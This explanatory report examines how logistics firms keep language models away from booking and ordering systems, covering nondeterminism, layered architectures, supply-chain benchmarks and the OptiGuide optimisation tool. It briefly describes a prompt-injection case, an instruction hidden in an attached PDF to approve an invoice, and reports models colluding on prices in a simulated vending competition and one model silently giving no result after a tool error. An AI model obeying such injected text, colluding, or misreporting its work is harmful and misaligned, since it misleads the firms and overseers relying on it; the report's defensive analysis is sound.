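# Separating language-model reasoning from execution in logistics systems

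## What is being separated in a logistics system, and why?

Logistics firms have begun to use language models to read emails, interpret requests and suggest what to do next. A language model is an AI system that produces text by sampling from learned probabilities, so the same request can give different answers. Many firms keep the model away from the step that moves freight. In this arrangement, called a layered design, the model drafts a request for a truck, conventional software calculates the price and checks the details, a person approves some cases, and conventional software books the truck.

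The language model drafts a proposal, which is a structured request for an action. The proposal has no effect until something else authorises it. An agent is a language model that can call software tools and take several steps towards a goal. Deterministic execution means that software does the same thing whenever it gets the same input in the same state.

### The systems that move goods

A transportation management system (TMS) plans shipments and books carriers. A warehouse management system (WMS) tracks stock and directs the work inside a building. An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system holds orders, purchases and accounts, usually with procurement software built in or attached. Each of these is a system of record, a database whose entries the firm treats as true and acts on. A wrong entry can send people and trucks to the wrong place, so it is more serious than a wrong sentence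 in a chat window, which can be harmless.

In a transportation management system (TMS), to "tender" a shipment is to offer it to a carrier. According to *Tender Shipment*, a help page for Oracle's TMS, one tender action sends the offer, starts a timer for the reply and changes the shipment's status. The shipper can still withdraw the offer at that point. When the carrier accepts, the software stops the timer and marks the shipment as accepted or booked. Oracle's *Accept Tender* describes a tender as "a contract to transport a shipment". Oracle's *Shipment Execution* explains that the software tenders some shipments automatically.

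Much of this traffic uses electronic data interchange (EDI), a family of standard formats for messages that computers exchange without human typing. *EDI Shipping*, from the US trucking company Old Dominion, lists the main ones: message 204 requests the pickup, 990 accepts or rejects it, 214 reports where the freight is, and 210 is the bill.

In a warehouse, the comparable step is a release. Microsoft's *Release to warehouse* describes the most automated version. Releasing an order creates a shipment and a wave (a batch of order lines that the software processes together), then a load for the truck and picking tasks on workers' mobile devices. In Microsoft's system, a planner can cancel a released wave or add lines to it but can't change the lines, and by then a worker may already be on the way to pick the items.

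In Microsoft's *Approve and confirm purchase orders*, a purchase order under "change management" starts as a draft, and a person or a rule must approve it before anyone can confirm it. Confirming the order stores an exact copy and runs budget checks if the firm has switched them on. After that, nobody can delete the order, but they can cancel any part that has not yet been received or invoiced. With change management off, an order is approved as soon as it is created, so a model with permission to create orders can, in effect, approve them too.

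Sending an order can also have legal effect. Under New York's statute *Offer and Acceptance in Formation of Contract*, a seller can accept an order for prompt shipment by promising to ship or by shipping, unless the wording or circumstances clearly indicate otherwise. An order that a firm sends by mistake can therefore become a contract without any further action by the firm.

### Why the same request can get different answers

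A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, and a low one concentrates it on the top-scoring token. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities.

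Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next actions. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order has a probability of 0.637, escalating the case 0.202, asking a clarifying question 0.142 and denying the request 0.019, so more than a third of runs would begin with an action other than the lookup. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the lookup rises to 0.869, but about one run in eight would still begin with another action. A different token may only change the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but it can change which tool an agent calls, and the result of that call feeds into everything the agent does next.

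Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the highest-scoring token. This removes the random draw but does not make an ordinary commercial service repeatable.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

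The answers varied because of other users' traffic. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the last digits of the result. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one ranks higher. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

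Responses can also vary for reasons other than batching. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can change the responses, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time and finds that responses can also vary because the server reuses stored work from earlier prompts with the same beginning.

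*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, gave different outputs for the same input roughly a quarter of the time. The open model llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time. Variation rose markedly when the researchers altered the input. These figures measure differences in text, but two differently worded drafts can propose the same truck booking. A firm would need to measure separately how often the proposed action differs.

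Outputs also vary for reasons other than arithmetic. An agent's input usually includes retrieved documents, earlier messages and live data as well as the user's request. If a truck has moved or a contract has changed since the last run, the input is different even if the user typed the same words. Vendors also update their models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and offers a "seed" to fix the random draws and a fingerprint to help customers notice changes.

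### Repeatability, correctness and authority

The randomness of language models is, on its own, a weak reason for firms to keep them away from their databases. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, points out that engineers have always built reliable systems out of unreliable parts, and that ordinary software is already unpredictable in many ways, from the timing of parallel processes to the behaviour of caches. Haldar proposes specifying clearly, testing the output and feeding the errors back.

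Haldar was writing about code, which a developer can run to see whether it works. That kind of check works only partly in freight. A test copy of the TMS can show that a tender has the right format, but not that the customer wanted it, and running the tender for real means making an offer to a carrier. Still, answering the objection requires saying more clearly what the separation is for. People tend to treat repeatability, correctness and authority as one property.

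A computation is repeatable if the same input in the same state always gives the same output. A repeatable computation can still produce a probabilistic forecast. For example, a demand forecasting program might simulate thousands of random weeks and estimate an 80% chance that a warehouse will ship between 400 and 600 pallets next week. Hydari and Iqbal note that a simulation with a fixed seed gives exactly the same results each time, provided the program and its numerical environment stay the same.

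Output is correct when it fits the facts and the firm's intentions. Deterministic code does not guarantee this. A pricing program that reads weights in kilograms as if they were pounds will understate every load by more than half every time it runs, so rerunning it will not expose the mistake. Repeatability does help an engineer find the fault once somebody has noticed the error.

Authority is the right to make an action take effect. A trainee may work out the right price for a load and still have no permission to offer it. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, build this distinction into their design. One part of the system decides whether to request an action, and another authorises and executes it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares the arrangement to an operating system, in which any program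 can request to write a file, but the kernel (the core that controls the hardware) grants or refuses the request.

Even if a vendor eliminated every source of variation, so that a model read the same email the same way each time, the reading could still be wrong. The model would also still have no permission to commit the firm to a price. The case for separation therefore depends on how often models are wrong, how much harm a wrong write does, and who has agreed to let them act, rather than on whether their output is random.

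### The layers in order

Designs differ in how they divide the work, but most of them contain the following layers in some form.

| Layer | Receives | Returns | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation: a language model | Emails, documents, messages, lookup results | A proposal | Write to a system of record or approve its own proposal |
| Calculation: pricing software or an optimisation engine, which finds the best plan under stated costs and constraints | A structured problem and data from the firm's records | A price, route or plan | Guess a missing input |
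| Checks: the validation layer, the automatic tests a proposal must pass | The proposal, the calculated figures and the current state of the order | A pass, a rejection or an escalation | Quietly alter the proposal |
| Human approval | Escalated proposals and the records behind them | Approval, correction or refusal | Send a corrected proposal past the checks |
| Execution: conventional software | An approved command | A change in the system of record, and any messages that follow | Reinterpret the command |
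| Record | Inputs, outputs and approvals from every layer | A history of the action | Overwrite earlier entries |

Escalation means sending a proposal to a person because a rule forbids automatic approval. The firm decides in advance that software may approve some proposals without a person. These are usually proposals for bounded actions, meaning that software the model cannot alter limits their type, size, frequency or duration.

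The order is looser in practice than it looks in a table. Yu and colleagues describe their divisions as boundaries of responsibility, not as a pipeline. A model might request a price, receive it, and revise the draft before any check. In the electricity control room of *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), the heavy calculation comes after validation and the operator's approval, because the proposal is a request to run a grid simulation. For freight, *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) recommends letting the model specify the problem flexibly and having independent software check feasibility and compare costs under the fleet's real constraints.

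The separation can also exist only on paper. Yu and colleagues point out that it becomes an enforceable security boundary only when the parts have separate credentials, privileges and ways of failing. If the service that runs the model also holds a password with full write access to the TMS, showing the parts separately on an architecture diagram does not protect the TMS. The same design calls for a new authorisation check at execution when an action has waited in a queue, since the situation may have changed. For example, the truck may have left after the action was approved.

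Yu and colleagues tried their architecture on an agent that checks investment portfolios, and the boundaries they probed held up. They call this initial evidence. It suggests that such boundaries can be built, but it doesn't show how many bad bookings they would prevent at a freight company.

### One email from Dallas to Atlanta

*How Would You Architect an AI-Native TMS*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, illustrates the layers well. It describes one practitioner's design, reports no trial or error rates, and ends by asking other developers how they would divide the layers.

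A customer writes to request pickup of 18 pallets in Dallas on Tuesday morning and delivery to "our Atlanta warehouse" by Thursday, and adds, "Use the same rate as last month." A dispatcher who knows the customer could probably book this in a few minutes. From the text alone, a model can get the pallet count, the cities and the days, but not the warehouse's address or last month's rate.

| In the email | What the model can extract | What is still missing | Where the rest comes from |
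|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pallets | 18 handling units | Weight, type of goods, kind of trailer | Lookup in order records, or the dispatcher |
| Dallas | Dallas, TX | The actual site and its address | Lookup in the customer's list of sites |
| Our Atlanta warehouse | Atlanta, GA | Which building, if there are several | Lookup, then the dispatcher if more than one fits |
| Tuesday morning | A pickup window, as text | The date and hours | Calculation from the email's date, or the dispatcher if the week is unclear |
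| By Thursday | A delivery deadline, as text | The date, and whether a truck can make it | Calculation of dates and travel time |
| Same rate as last month | An instruction with no number in it | The earlier shipment, the contract and the price | Lookup, calculation, and the dispatcher if several shipments match |

*Harris Teeter 204 Motor Carrier Load Tender* (2025), the specification that the US grocery company Kroger gives its carriers, shows how large the gap is. Its sample message has eight-digit dates, a code for the destination warehouse, a 53-foot dry trailer, a gross weight of 30,710 pounds, a volume of 1,701.32 cubic feet and a contract reference. The format is only for full truckloads, and the Dallas email doesn't include enough information to determine whether 18 pallets will fill a truck.

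In the interpretation layer, the model returns a draft with six fields and leaves the rate in the customer's own words, because a dollar figure at this stage would have no source. The forum author applies the same rule to late trucks. The model may report the last GPS position and list the cause of the delay as unknown, but it may not give traffic as the cause just because traffic is plausible.

Lookup and calculation come next. Software finds the facilities, converts "Tuesday" to a date, accounts for the one-hour time difference between the two cities and checks whether the delivery window is possible. The rate is harder to determine. If the customer shipped three loads on this route last month at two different prices, one of them for a rush job, no formula can determine which price the customer meant. The contract behind the lower price may also have expired. If the firm is a broker that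 hires outside carriers, the carrier's price matters too, and it may have risen since last month.

The checks compare the completed draft with the active contract and the requirements for equipment, weight and goods. They also have to handle hostile text, such as an instruction in an attached PDF to approve an invoice. This attack, called prompt injection, succeeds if the model follows the instruction instead of treating it as data. In the forum author's design, the model's output is never sufficient authorisation, so the checks should still reject the resulting request.

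Anything unresolved goes to a dispatcher, who sees the proposed action with its source records and any conflicts between them. Here the dispatcher would probably have to email the customer to ask which rate applies. After approval, a separate service sends the command to the TMS and creates the load. No carrier has committed to anything yet. Awarding the load to a carrier is also on the author's list of actions a model should not take independently, so it needs its own approval before a tender goes out for a carrier to answer.

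The author expects this process to make decisions "reproducible" if somebody disputes the rate three weeks later, though "traceable" would be the better word, because running the model again on the same email might produce a different draft. The firm therefore has to store the original draft, the records the model received and the rule that allowed the booking. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging much the same things for any agent, along with each tool's results and any retries, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged.

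## How reliable are language models when they place the orders themselves?

In the Dallas example, the model only drafts a request, and other software and a dispatcher do the rest. How much of that a firm needs depends on how well a model would do alone. Several research groups have tested this, all in simulations, by letting models place orders directly. The most detailed test, in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), uses the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s.

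### The Beer Game

A factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer form a supply chain. Each week, every firm decides how many cases of beer to order from the firm above it. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two weeks to arrive once the supplier ships it. Holding a case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer costs 1.00 a week. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. Their shared goal is to minimize the chain's total cost.

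Customer demand is simple, at four cases a week for four weeks and then eight a week until the end. The delays cause the trouble. A wholesaler who runs out orders extra, sees nothing arrive the next week and orders extra again, forgetting the beer already on its way. The distributor then mistakes those inflated orders for real demand. A small change in demand at the shop becomes a huge swing in orders at the factory, which supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect.

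Long and colleagues put a language model in each of the four seats. Every week, the model received a short text with its stock, unfilled orders, latest incoming order and costs, and the number it returned became its order. They ran the 25-week game 30 times per model, with the same demand and instructions each time.

| Model in all four seats | Mean total cost | Costliest run | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
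|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The ranges in the study's text differ slightly from those in the table, which is safer to rely on. One range, 26% to 45%, leaves out Llama, and the other, 13% to 46%, comes from a 20-week version of the game. A firm that let GPT-5 mini run this chain would pay about 3,900 in an average game and more than twice that in the worst one, even though what customers bought was the same in both.

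A model can also vary little and still perform badly. In the 20-week game, the older GPT-4o mini varied least, at 13%, but incurred costs of 7,093, more than double the average for student teams. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Microsoft's Phi-4 broke the basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases, although ordinary code could at least detect that kind of failure.

### Are the models better than people?

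The headline result is that the best set-up cut costs by up to 80% compared with human teams. The human benchmark comes from 12 cohorts at Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students in total, who played under the same conditions. The 80% belongs to Qwen-3 4B in the 20-week game, with a spending cap and with customer demand visible to every firm. That set-up cost 652, against a student average of 3,207. (One of the study's own tables labels this model Qwen2.5 3B, which is a different model.)

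The student average is a poor benchmark because a few teams with very high costs pull it up. Long and colleagues dropped one team with a cost of 208,920. The other eleven ranged from 696 to 8,785, with a median of 1,735. GPT-5 mini with no extra help had a cost of 2,142, which is 33% below the student mean but worse than the median team. The best student team did nearly as well as the best AI set-up. In the 25-week game, the best student team's cost was 1,583, almost exactly Qwen-3 4B's average.

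So the small model plays about as well as a good student team and avoids the collapses that ruined the bad ones. Long and colleagues also cite earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well at this game as students. But a firm would rarely be replacing a person who orders without a formula. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes ordering formulas as the backbone of modern inventory systems, and the Beer Game study's cost comparisons don't include an ordering formula.

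The results also depended heavily on the information the model received. Showing every firm the current customer demand lowered costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of demand history and a volatility analysis helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone.

The wording of the prompt also affected costs. Changing the stated goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The researchers describe the effect on advanced models as negligible, but their detailed results show Qwen's cost rising from 728 to 1,236 and GPT-5 mini's from 2,142 to 2,620. This sensitivity might worry a firm more than the randomness, because someone rewording a sentence in the prompt could raise costs by 70% without changing any code.

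### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect is about orders swinging from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues noticed something else when they laid the 30 games side by side. The orders for the same week differed between games that should have been identical, and they differed more at each step up the chain. They call this agent bullwhip. If $q_{k,t}$ is the order that firm $k$ places in week $t$, and the variance runs over the repeated games $r$, the measure is

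$$\Psi_k(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_r(q_{k,t})}{\mathrm{Var}_r(q_{k-1,t})}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the variance between runs grew from one firm to the next. For example, if the wholesaler's orders for week 15 have a variance of 4 across the 30 games and the distributor's have a variance of 20, the ratio is 5. A similar ratio compares the variance of one firm's orders from one week to the next. With Qwen-3 4B, the variance grew both along the supply chain and over time. In week 15, it was barely visible at the retailer but obvious further up the chain, and the distributor's orders varied more between runs as the game went on.

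To find the source, the researchers split the variance of an order into two parts, where $D$ is the sequence of customer demand:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q_{k,t}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[q_{k,t}\mid D]\big)}_{\text{demand}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(q_{k,t}\mid D)\big]}_{\text{decision}}$$

The demand part is how much the average order changes when customer demand changes, and the decision part is how much orders vary when demand is the same. Sharing sales data and smoothing forecasts, the usual remedies for the bullwhip effect, mainly reduce the demand part. Long and colleagues isolated the decision part by fixing demand at four cases every week. A sensible player would settle on ordering four. The models' orders still varied, and the variation increased further up the supply chain.

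A simplified mathematical model shows why small errors don't stay small. Suppose every firm forecasts by smoothing past orders, orders up to a target stock level, and makes a random error with variance $\sigma^2$ in setting that target. The decision variance at firm $k$ is then at least

$$2\sigma^2\left(1+\Gamma+\dots+\Gamma^{k-1}\right), \qquad \Gamma = 1+2\theta\lambda+\frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

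Here $\theta$ is the number of weeks of forecast demand that the target covers, and $\lambda$ is the weight that the forecast puts on the latest order. With illustrative values of $\theta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, $\Gamma$ is 2.6. The retailer's variance is $2\sigma^2$ and the factory's is at least $56\sigma^2$, or 28 times as much. The formula assumes independent errors and permits negative orders, and Long and colleagues don't claim that language models order this way. But it does show that once an error occurs, delays and forecasts alone can amplify it.

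### Why voting did not help

A common remedy for an inconsistent model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples per order, but neither reduced the spread between runs or eliminated the extreme orders. Taking the median didn't help either.

Their explanation is that the models lack a stable ordering policy. The models overreact to backlogs and neglect beer that is already on its way, so a hundred samples repeat the same mistake. This can't fully explain the spread between games, because a model with a bad but fixed policy would place the same bad orders in every game. The spread also needs a source of randomness, which the simplified model includes. In that model, voting shrinks each error, but the supply chain amplifies whatever remains. If several order sizes are about equally likely, even a vote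 of 100 can pick different sizes in different games.

A perfectly repeatable server would make identical games come out the same, but it would not stop the overreaction. A customer who bought one extra case could still set off a different and equally wild series of orders.

### A spending cap and retraining

Two other remedies did work. One was a budget that the agents' orders could not exceed. In the 20-week game, it cut total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen-3 4B. Llama's results remained erratic, with the coefficient of variation falling only from 46% to 37%. The cap helped Qwen much more in the 25-week game, where panic orders have longer to do damage.

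The researchers set that cap at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance because they had scripted it, whereas a real firm would have to guess future demand. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose cap gives little protection and a tight one stops the agent from responding to a genuine surge.

The other remedy was to retrain Qwen-3 4B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the results of its actions. The software runs a batch of games with random customer demand. For each order, it adds up the firm's costs from that week to the end of the game and compares the total with the same firm's totals from the same week in the other games. Training makes orders followed by below-average costs more likely and the rest less likely. All four firms share one model, which learns from all four positions, but during play each agent sees only its own situation.

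| Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks | Mean total cost | Costliest run | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Retrained | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

(The costs in the middle row are calculated from the percentage reductions in the study.) The cap improves consistency as much as retraining does, without any training. Retraining also lowers the cost of the orders. Combining the two added only a little further improvement.

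When each firm retrained a separate model on its own costs, the results were worse than with no retraining. Long and colleagues conclude that successful training needs cost information from the whole chain. But their best retrained version also scored each order on the later costs of the firm that placed it, so the important difference may be the shared model and its pooled experience. Either way, independent companies would have to share data or a model with their suppliers and customers, which they may be reluctant to do.

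These numbers are a poor guide to how large the errors would be at a real firm in late 2026. Qwen-3 4B is tiny by current standards, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick are old, and a stronger model could make much smaller errors. The game also has only one product and fixed delivery times, and its players can't talk to each other, whereas a real supplier who received an absurd order would probably call to check it. But in a real firm, too, good average results can hide terrible individual runs, and a chain of automated buyers can amplify inconsistency that looks harmless in any one of them.

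Consistency doesn't guarantee low cost, either. *Factory-simulator* (2026) describes a study of a three-stage supply chain in which the set-up with the least bullwhip was not the cheapest for either Gemini model tested.

### Following a long procedure

Placing an order means choosing one number a week, but a lot of logistics work is more tedious, such as finding out why an order is stuck. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) tests this kind of work with a simulated e-commerce database. One customer order can split into several fulfilment orders, and each of those into several warehouse orders, with separate records for errors and cancellations. The model has to call the right lookup tools in the right sequence. Easy questions take fewer than 15 steps and the hardest take more than 25. A script that follows the correct procedure collects the true answer, and the model is scored on how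 often it retrieves the same information.

| Model | Without written procedure | With written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 46.9% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5 | 35.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.6% | 39.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 26.5% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.2% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 16.3% |

Without instructions, every model failed more often than it succeeded. Giving GPT-5 the step-by-step procedure that human experts use raised its score on the hardest questions from 14.3% to 88.6%. Many other models stopped partway through the procedure, despite being told in the prompt to cover everything.

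Some of the errors would be serious in practice. In one case, the lookup tool returned "in transit" for a warehouse order, but the model's answer listed it as cancelled. In another, the model called a tool with a misnamed field, got an error message, and stopped without retrying or mentioning that it had no result.

Guan and colleagues got better scores from several models by dropping the written procedure. They had the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls, ran five attempts in parallel and took a majority vote, which brought Claude 4 Sonnet to 75.5%. A single attempt in the same style reached 71.4%, so the vote added only about four points. Voting also suits a lookup better than a beer order, because a lookup has one right answer and a wrong answer doesn't change the next week's stock.

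The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tools can place, change or cancel anything. The benchmark measures whether a model gathers its facts properly before it proposes an action, but not how many wrong shipments would follow.

### Newer models against a fixed rule

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests newer models than the Beer Game study did and compares them with an ordering formula, which the earlier study lacked. The model runs purchasing for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each week it reads a dashboard of stock, freight prices, port delays, canal traffic and supplier scores, then chooses a quantity, a route and a supplier, and writes down its reasons. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit, and every lost sale costs $20. Hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, come and go.

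The model is compared with a textbook rule that tops stock and incoming orders up to about 93 units every week and uses nothing else on the dashboard. The model scores 0 if its costs match the rule's, and 1 if they match those of a statistical program that uses the same dashboard plus the true probabilities of each disruption.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average score | Cases cheaper than the rule |
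|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models were good at detecting disruptions, usually in the week they began, but two still did worse on average than a rule that uses no information about disruptions. In one case Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a congested port, then counted 104 units in transit as usable cover, although many were stuck behind that congestion. It ordered nothing more by sea and ended with four weeks of empty shelves, which cost $660 to $823 a week. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It used air freight, locked in freight rates for four weeks and ordered 80 more units, when 117 were already in transit and sales were about 20 a week.

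Deb and Krishnan discarded cases in which the rule and the statistical program cost nearly the same. That choice should favour anything that reads the dashboard, so the two negative scores are more striking. They ran each case only once per model, so the results are little help in judging how much a model's choices vary between runs. Still, the study is some of the best evidence for a layered design specifically, rather than for general caution, because the models read the situation well but chose quantities badly, and a layered design leaves quantities to the calculation layer.

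It is unclear whether newer models place better orders. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has a model play the retailer in a larger version of the Beer Game, while fixed formulas run the other three firms. With plain step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-V3 had a cost of 25,400 and its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a cost of 46,700. But five of the seven prompting methods tried with V4-Pro ended on the same 46,700, and so did one method with a different model, GLM-5.2. Identical figures from different methods look more like a shared fallback or a fault in the test software than real ordering decisions. GLM-5.2's other results ranged from 19,900 to 36,900 depending on the method, so here too the set-up around the model matters a lot.

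Most tests of models from the summer of 2026 are broader, with ordering stock as one part of running a business. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models operate an online shop for a simulated year and bargain with suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its capital about 14-fold, which is evidence against the idea that models can't manage stock, but it ranked 16th out of 18 at avoiding fraud. The benchmark's own software separates decisions from language. Fixed rules decide every price and concession that a simulated supplier offers, and a language model only puts the decision into words.

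Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a similar year-long test with a vending machine business, in which the headline score is an average of five runs. Averages like this hide the spread that the Beer Game study found. A bank balance also doesn't show how a model behaved to earn its profit. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices by email when they ran competing machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Real competitors who fixed a minimum price could be breaking the law.

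The broadest comparison with a formula comes from InventoryBench, the set of 1,320 ordering problems in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. *SabreAgent* (2026) lists InventoryBench scores for three small, fast models, where higher is better. A standard ordering formula scored 0.445. When the models ordered directly, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.495, and GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast each scored about 0.46. The models' overall advantage was modest, and the formula scored higher than all three in two of the six groups of problems. Gemini 3 Flash got the highest score among these methods, 0.538, when it started from the formula's recommendation and could revise it.

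A model can also write the ordering rule once and leave conventional software to apply it every week. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) examines one such rule, which adjusts orders for uncertainty about future stock. Adding that adjustment to an established rule lowered costs in all 19 settings tested, by an average of 0.447%. The gain is small, but a written rule gives the same order whenever the stock and the forecast are the same.

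## How does a language model hand a problem to an optimisation engine, and what can go wrong?

Results like those in STOCKTAKE make it look sensible to leave the quantities to an optimisation engine, also called a solver. A solver can't work from an email, so someone has to turn the email into mathematics first. A language model can now do much of that work, but if it mistranslates the email, the solver will find the best plan for the wrong problem.

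### A coffee company in equations

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, a Microsoft system that lets planners ask questions about an existing plan in plain English. Its accuracy figures are out of date because it ran on GPT-4, but it is still a clear example of how a language model hands a problem to an optimisation engine. The paper's running example is a company that buys coffee beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two roasteries and ships light and dark roast to three cafés.

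An optimisation model has variables, an objective and constraints. The variables are the quantities the company has to choose. Here $x_{s,r}$ is the number of units that roastery $r$ buys from supplier $s$, and $y^L_{r,\ell}$ and $y^D_{r,\ell}$ are the units of light and dark roast that it ships to café $\ell$. The objective is the number to make as small as possible, in this case the total cost:

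$$\min \; \sum_{s,r} c_{s,r}\,x_{s,r} + \sum_{r,\ell}\left(h^L_r\,y^L_{r,\ell} + h^D_r\,y^D_{r,\ell}\right) + \sum_{r,\ell} g_{r,\ell}\left(y^L_{r,\ell}+y^D_{r,\ell}\right)$$

The prices $c$, $h$ and $g$ are for buying, roasting and shipping one unit. The constraints are the rules that any plan has to obey:

$$\sum_r x_{s,r}\le C_s, \qquad \sum_s x_{s,r}=\sum_\ell \left(y^L_{r,\ell}+y^D_{r,\ell}\right), \qquad \sum_r y^L_{r,\ell}\ge D^L_\ell, \qquad \sum_r y^D_{r,\ell}\ge D^D_\ell$$

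No supplier can exceed its capacity $C_s$, each roastery ships exactly what it buys, and each café gets at least the light and dark roast it needs. All quantities are whole numbers.

In the paper's sample data, the three suppliers can provide 150, 50 and 100 units, and the cafés need 230 in total. The cheapest plan costs 2,470 (calculated from that data). Roastery 1 buys from supplier 3, and roastery 2 buys from suppliers 1 and 2.

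### One question, step by step

Suppose a planner asks, "What if we prohibit shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2?" OptiGuide first wraps the question in a longer prompt, which contains example questions with the code that answers them and a description of some helper functions that engineers wrote. GPT-4 replies with code, and the important part is one line:

`model.addConstr(x['supplier1', 'roastery2'] == 0)`

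This adds a constraint that sets the quantity on that route to zero. The rest of the model stays as the engineers wrote it.

A component called the safeguard then checks whether the code is valid. If it isn't, the safeguard either retries with a proposed fix or gives the planner an error message. Valid code goes to the commercial solver Gurobi, which solves the whole problem again with the extra constraint. GPT-4 then explains the result in English and compares the new cost with the old one. With the sample data, the ban raises the cost from 2,470 to 2,760, because roastery 2 loses its main supplier and most of the roasting moves to roastery 1.

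A language model can write the code correctly in more than one way. Setting the shipping cost on that route to ten billion has the same effect as banning it, so Li and colleagues grade the final answer rather than the code's wording.

The safeguard does not check whether the code does what the planner asked. Li and colleagues saw cases where the code ran smoothly but was totally wrong, for instance because of a mistake in matching names. Code meant to ban a supplier's routes might search for "Supplier 1" when the data spells it "supplier1". It would find no such route, add no constraint and run without an error. The solver would then return the old plan at 2,470, and GPT-4 would report that the ban would cost nothing.

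### How often the answers were right

OptiGuide with GPT-4 averaged 93% accuracy across five test scenarios. The scoring was strict, since the model passed a set of closely related questions, usually 10 to 30, only if it answered all of them correctly. But the prompt included worked examples from the same set. Accuracy fell to 84% when the ten examples came from other types of question, and to 59% with no examples.

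Microsoft then used the system in the supply chain of Azure, its cloud business, where a solver decides which supplier provides each cluster of servers, when it arrives and where in the data centre it goes. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) reports around 90% accuracy for this deployment, which covered the most common what-if questions, and estimates that it saved planners about 23% of the time they spent investigating such decisions. These are company figures, as most of the authors work at Microsoft, and the chapter doesn't explain how the time saved was measured.

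One wrong answer in ten is more tolerable here than it would be in software that ships servers, because planners use the changed plan only to compare it with the existing one. A wrong answer can mislead a planner, but it can't send a server to the wrong building. Simchi-Levi and colleagues want to go further and let a planner report that a factory is closed for a week and get a new plan. In that case, a bad edit would change the actual plan unless somebody caught it.

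### Half of what?

Some questions have no single right translation. In one of OptiGuide's test questions, a supplier can provide "only half of the quantity". The answer key halves the supplier's capacity, but a planner might well mean half of the current order. In another, demand for light coffee at a café rises by some number, which the key treats as a percentage. Café 1 needs 20 units, so most readers would take a rise "by 10" to mean 30 units, but the key uses 22.

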